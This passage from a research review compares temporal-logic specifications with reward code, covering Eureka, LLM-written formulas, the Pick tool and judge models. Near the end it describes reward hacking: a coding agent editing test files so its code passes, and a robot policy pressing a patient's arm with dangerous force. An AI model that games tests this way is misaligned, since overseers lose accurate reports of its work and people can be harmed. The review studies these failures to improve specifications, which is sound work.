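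English words can also introduce mistakes. The group of 57 students used a language that called the *next* operator "after". Some wrote "red after (not red)", as they might in ordinary English, and the software accepted it as a formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator in their last round and persuaded the maintainers of Alloy, a related modelling language, to change its syntax so that such formulas would produce an error.

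Examples may work better if software chooses them. People tend to draw runs that succeed, whereas a program can search for runs that only just satisfy the formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest finding these runs with the robustness scores of signal temporal logic, where they would score slightly above zero. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several formulas and asking which one is correct. This would suit formulas written by language models. Neither group tested its proposal in these papers.

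People can also check what they wrote by watching the robot, and this works equally well for rewards. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) built Polaris, a tool that lets people program robots through goals and gives them visual feedback on their programs. Participants in the Chicago study could also watch simulations of their programs from random starting positions, but 40 per cent of the goals-only programs they submitted were still wrong.

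Training probably helps somewhat. Researchers wrote fewer incorrect formulas than students did, although they also answered fewer questions, some with clearer wording than the students saw. Greenman and colleagues offer a free online LTL Tutor but caution that explanations alone seldom remove a misconception and that learners usually need to work on problems themselves. Siu and colleagues recommend that people who check specifications learn from auditors and lawyers, who practise finding cases that break the rules.

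### A direct test of formulas against reward code

Researchers would have to give people the same tasks and ask some to write temporal formulas and others to write reward code to find out whether formulas reduce mistakes. The coffee errand, the request bell and "exactly one cup" would be suitable tasks because they involve order, repetition and prohibitions. Researchers would show participants successful and failed runs instead of a written description, which might favour whichever language it resembled.

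Both groups should have the same detectors for coffee, plants and the office, and the same simulator for testing their work. The reward code should be able to use flags that the agent can observe. Otherwise the study would partly measure the benefit of memory, as several of the training experiments did.

To score each formula or reward, the researchers could use an exact planning algorithm to compute its best policies on a small grid, which would separate mistakes in the specification from failures of learning. They would then compare those policies with a hidden definition of the task. A specification should count as correct only if all its best policies meet that definition. Otherwise an ambiguous reward could pass by luck, as it could in the study by Rani and colleagues. The grid should also allow loops and slippery floors. Running the same specifications on altered floor plans would take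 little extra work and would show how well they transfer.

An experiment could test reading with a separate group of people. Each person would read a formula or a reward, and half of each kind would contain a loophole. The person would describe a run that exploits the loophole or say that there is none. Scoring the faulty and sound specifications separately would show whether people are biased towards judging a specification sound.

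Two more groups would help explain the result. One would write formulas from a catalogue of patterns, and the other would write reward code using a library of functions for the same patterns. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from having tested parts, not from temporal logic.

The study would need to be larger than most of those above. If 50 per cent of people write a correct reward and 65 per cent write a correct formula, researchers would need about 170 people in each group, each completing one task, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several tasks would reduce that number, though people who misunderstand an operator in one task will probably misunderstand it in the next.

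## Do language models that write rewards and formulas change the answer?

A language model can write a page of reward code in seconds, so long code no longer takes much effort to produce. Checking it still takes a lot of work, and a system that writes hundreds of versions adds to that work. Models write temporal formulas just as quickly, and these can look right but specify the wrong behavior.

### Eureka

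Most systems that generate rewards follow a loop like the one in Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. The language model GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward function that came with it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A separate fitness function measures how well each policy does the task, and the system keeps the best reward.
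4. GPT-4 reads how each term of that reward changed during training, and uses this to write the next 16.

Eureka ran this loop for five rounds and started afresh five times, so a single task could take 400 training runs.

One example in the paper is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object. As printed, the first version adds the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which rewards the hand for staying away. The revised version fixes this mistake and penalizes spinning the object faster than 0.5. It has three terms and seven tuned numbers.

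The new penalty is also faulty, because above the limit it shrinks as the speed rises. It equals 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) there, so the hand loses 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.0001 at a speed of 2. A reader who trusted the variable's name, `angular_velocity_penalty`, would miss the problem. The loop won't necessarily remove it either, since a policy can do the task well despite a faulty term.

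Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, because their breakdown lists 24 tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the experts. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to their rewards. Eureka, however, could pick the best of hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function later used to evaluate its choice.

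Eureka automates the guidance for the learner, but a person still has to define the task by writing that fitness function. For 20 of the tasks, it returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and someone had already written it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) criticises Eureka for being unable to define good performance itself. For the coffee task, Eureka would need something like the original seven lines as its fitness function, and would then write the pickup bonus and the penalty for moving.

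### What later systems added

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared Eureka with five other systems on up to 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every system but one trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which maintains several separate populations of rewards and combines promising ones, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as giving the model advice on reward engineering or a description of the agent's behaviour, and only four clearly helped.

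Even revising the rewards sometimes added little. On ten robot-arm tasks, Eureka did about as well when it wrote 80 rewards at once, without feedback, as when it wrote eight at a time over ten rounds. But when it was limited to 16 rewards, several rounds of feedback helped on three of the ten tasks.

The same paper measured whether revision brings a reward closer to the one supplied with the benchmark. On its scale, 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four systems tested started at about 0.2 and got no closer over five rounds of revision. Across the four systems and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies. A generated reward can therefore train a good policy even if it describes the task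 poorly.

The benchmark's own reward can also miss harmful behaviour. In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained on a generated reward earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make generated code easier to manage. Their system keeps a pool of reward modules, each with a name, a list of inputs and a plain-language description. In each round, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, and the reward is a weighted sum of the most promising ones. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

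On 17 simulated tasks, MLREF's average score was 25.2 per cent higher than the best rival's for locomotion and 6.6 per cent higher for manipulation. The manipulation lead comes from two of the ten tasks; on the other eight, Eureka averaged 0.74 and MLREF 0.73. Named modules should still be easier for a person to check than one long function, although the experiments didn't test this. MLREF reused modules only between rounds of the same task, so the results can't show whether a module helps with a new task.

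### Do generated rewards transfer?

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) did test transfer to new environments. Its system wrote rewards for a simulated body with muscles on flat ground, then reused them without changes on other terrain and with other bodies. The paper reports strong generalisation, and even a slight improvement with an injured body. A reward for pouring from a bottle also worked with a different learning algorithm.

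These results are evidence against a general claim that reward code transfers badly. They don't contradict the slip example, where a penalty stopped working because the new environment changed how often the agent incurred it. A locomotion reward may need little retuning, because moving forward is worth roughly the same on rough ground as on flat ground.

A language model can avoid the need for transfer by writing a new reward for each task, but it then needs a symbolic description of the environment to refer to in its code. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a system in which an expert supplies this description as Python classes, which is much the same work as building a labelling function.

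### Translating ordinary language into formulas

Language models can also translate a request into LTL, and software can check some properties of the result automatically. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), passing these checks was weak evidence that a formula was correct. The system produced a grammatical formula for 93.7 per cent of its test requests, and for 86.2 per cent the formula was also satisfiable and not trivial. But only 27.8 per cent of the formulas were equivalent to the intended ones, so in at least 58 per cent of cases the formula passed every check but was wrong.

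General-purpose models did worse on this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, got 15.4 per cent right with five examples in its prompt. These models date from 2024, and newer work is more encouraging. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models scored perfectly or nearly so on most requirements after seeing a few examples. They were right every time on one requirement that the researchers had rated as hard. Whether a requirement had a regular structure mattered more than how complicated it looked.

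One of the remaining errors was an "if-then" that pointed the wrong way. In the office, "the robot may enter the office only if it has coffee" should become:

**always (if *office*, then *has coffee*)**

The reversed formula, "always (if *has coffee*, then *office*)", requires the robot to be in the office whenever it has coffee. If the coffee machine is outside the office, the robot can satisfy the formula only by never getting coffee.

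*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that models succeeded less often at translation when the formula was larger, its temporal operators were more deeply nested, or its automaton had more modes. The length of the English request had a less consistent effect. Large and deeply nested formulas are probably also the hardest to read, which makes it harder to rely on a person to catch the errors.

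A correct translation also has to refer to the right facts. English and Walker (2025) found in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* that existing systems translated the logic of a request accurately but had difficulty connecting its propositions to a particular environment. A system might correctly produce "eventually *coffee*" but fail to link *coffee* to the right objects or sensor readings. This difficulty may partly explain why results vary so much between studies, because the test in *NeuroNL2LTL* required the system to use context.

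### Reward machines written by models

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write both a reward machine and the Python code that detects its events. One copy of the model drafts the machine, another criticises it, and a person can correct the result. Each mode of the machine has an instruction, such as "pick up a blue key", which the policy receives as input.

On three long grid tasks with keys and locked doors, agents with a generated machine earned nearly the maximum reward, while the other agents made no progress. Of those other agents, the ones that learned by trial and error were rewarded only for finishing the task, except for one that also got a bonus for exploring. The result is therefore good evidence that intermediate rewards help, but it doesn't show that a generated machine beats generated reward code.

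The instructions let the agent reuse what it had learned. After training on two tasks, it completed a third made up of familiar steps without further training. This was a single demonstration in one environment. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had language models of different sizes write machines and detectors for 1,000 tasks. The larger models were correct more often, but another language model judged correctness. One model, Mistral-Small, was better at writing the machines than the detectors.

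In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) used a stricter test, comparing generated machines with reference machines written by experts. Gemma-4-31B wrote ten machines for each of 12 short commands, such as "open both the drawer and the window". Of these 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to the reference, and the other six were malformed, which software can detect. When the model was given the propositions instead of choosing them itself, all 120 were correct.

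These commands are much simpler than many of the requests in the LTL tests, so the 95 per cent doesn't show that reward machines are easier to generate than formulas. The training experiments also used the expert-written machines, so they didn't test the effect of an error in a generated one.

Parac and Ardon also tested the same model as a detector by having it look at images and report which propositions were true. On a task where a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both, the agent succeeded in 53 per cent of runs with the model's labels and 97 per cent with correct ones. The model often misjudged whether the drawer and the window were closed. On the other 11 tasks, replacing the model's labels with correct ones made almost no difference.

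This depended on keeping a probability for each mode and using known constraints, for example that a robot can't open a locked drawer. When the system treated the labels as correct, it succeeded on the locking task only 16 per cent of the time. To calculate the probabilities, Parac and Ardon needed the model's error rates, which they estimated from a small set of correctly labelled runs, so some labelling by hand was still necessary.

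### Choosing a formula by example

If a model can write several formulas for the same request, a person doesn't have to judge any of them directly. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present a tool called Pick that shows the user concrete runs on which the candidates disagree. Suppose the request is "serve exactly one cup" and there are two candidates:

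- eventually (*served* and next always not *served*)
- (not *served*) until (*served* and next always not *served*)

Pick might show a run in which the robot serves two cups. The first formula allows this and the second doesn't, so a user who rejects the run votes against the first formula. By default, two such votes eliminate a formula, and a formula can win only if the user has accepted a run that satisfies it. If no formula survives, the user learns that the request was unclear, that their answers were inconsistent, or that the model produced nothing suitable.

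This method relies on the limits of formal languages. For any two LTL formulas, software can decide whether they mean the same thing and, if not, produce a run that satisfies only one. No algorithm can do this for every pair of reward programs. Even a run on which two rewards give different totals may not be informative, because both can still have the same best policy.

Pick also works for regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and for rules about who may access a document. Prasad and colleagues tested these in two separate studies, each with three groups of 50 people. In each study, one group chose from a list of candidates without help. The other two used Pick, either with the list visible or with it hidden. The table shows the percentage who reached the right answer, with the four problems on regular expressions first and the three on access rules after them:

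| Problem | List only | Pick, list visible | Pick, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a *b* in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates (no candidate is correct) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Names of variables | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access to accounts | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access to grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Access to servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

In both studies, the groups with Pick did better on every problem, although the difference was not significant for variable names or servers. In the regular expression study, 13 people in the group without Pick used such expressions regularly, and none of them solved both the word problem and the date problem. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference. In Hurley and colleagues' earlier study, people who drew their own examples were not significantly more accurate, so it seems to matter that software chooses the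 examples.

The evidence for LTL is weaker. Fifty people with no assumed knowledge of LTL used Pick on three problems about coloured lights and chose the right formula 56 per cent of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL were right on the same problems 43 and 44 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement came from "red is on exactly once", where one wrong candidate misused "eventually" in the same way as in the cup example. The differences on the other two problems were not significant.

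The trained people had to write a formula, though, while the novices only had to classify runs, and the right formula was always among the candidates. The study also had no group of novices without the tool. It shows that novices given an easier task can match trained people, but not how much Pick helped. The wrong candidates came from the trained people's answers, not from a language model, whose errors might be easier or harder to spot.

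Pick also can't reveal a loophole that all the candidates share. If every formula allows the robot to block the office bell, the tool may show a run with no requests. Most users would accept this run, since nobody in it is waiting for coffee.

### Executable checks

Language models are themselves often trained with reinforcement learning. When the task is to write a program, the reward can come from running unit tests, which are short programs that call the new code and compare its output with the expected output. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. These tests are reward code, usually without shaping, and they can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

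Prasad and colleagues give an example of a short check that does both, though they present it only as something hard to inspect. They asked GPT-5 for a regular expression that recognises dates written as day, month and year. The first answer expects the month first, so it rejects 31-01-2024 and accepts 01-31-2024. They then asked for a version that also checks whether the date exists. The new expression is four times as long and handles leap years, but it groups its alternatives incorrectly. If the whole text has to match, it rejects 07-05-2024, which is a valid date. If only the beginning has to match, it accepts 07-99-2024.

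A model trained against either expression would lose reward for some correct dates and could earn it for impossible ones. A regular expression is also a declarative specification, and its precise meaning for every piece of text made it possible to find these errors but did not prevent them.

Tests that run on a finished program also say nothing about how the model produced it. Suppose a coding agent can edit the test files. A temporal specification could cover the whole run:

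**(always not *tests edited*) and eventually *tests pass***

A labelling function could read both facts from a log of the agent's actions. This would rule out one way of cheating, but *tests pass* would still be true of any program that passes only because of a gap in the tests.

### Rubrics and judges

Many tasks for language models have no test that a program can run. For these tasks, another model can judge how well an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, which is a list of criteria in ordinary language, such as "the answer explains its reasoning". Rubrics are declarative, but they aren't formal specifications, because ordinary language leaves some cases unclear and the verdict depends on the judge.

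Some robotics systems use judges in a similar way. RDA, one of the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, has a model split an instruction into subtasks and score images of the robot against each one. It then uses the scores to choose which generated reward to keep. An improved version of RDA outperformed all but one of the published systems that had access to the benchmark's score, so this kind of judgement can be useful.

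It works less well when the images don't show what matters. The researchers' own ratings of whether the robot in a video had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark's score for a robot arm (0.78), but much less for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26), where success depends on things like contact force and speed. The researchers also found that a model had scored some clips in which the camera's view hid the outcome.

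The criteria can also be vague. The two raters largely agreed on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but agreed less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). A formula doesn't remove this vagueness either, unless somebody first defines "naturally" as a proposition.

Parac and Ardon's experiments come closest to comparing the two approaches. In two baseline methods, a model judged images against the whole command, and its verdict served as the reward. In their own method, the same model only reported individual facts, and a reward machine kept track of progress. The table gives success rates for six of the 12 tasks:

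| Task | Model judges the whole command (better baseline) | Model labels facts for a reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Grid: three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Robot arm: cube in drawer, window open | 0.02 | 0.73 |
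| 3D room: three balls in order, no boxes | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The reward machine outperformed the baselines on all 12 tasks, but it relied on an expert to write it and on correctly labelled runs to estimate the model's error rates. The baselines had no equivalent of those runs.

A smaller test suggests that much of the advantage on ordered tasks comes from memory. The command was "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", and the model had to estimate progress from images in shuffled order. Its estimates correlated with the true order at 0.54. When the environment turned visited objects yellow, so that each image showed what the agent had already done, the correlation rose to 0.88. Splitting the run at the first subgoal, as a reward machine does, raised it to 0.99. For the command "reach a red object or a triangle", which needs no memory, judging the two parts separately instead of together barely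 raised the correlation, from 0.93 to 0.94.
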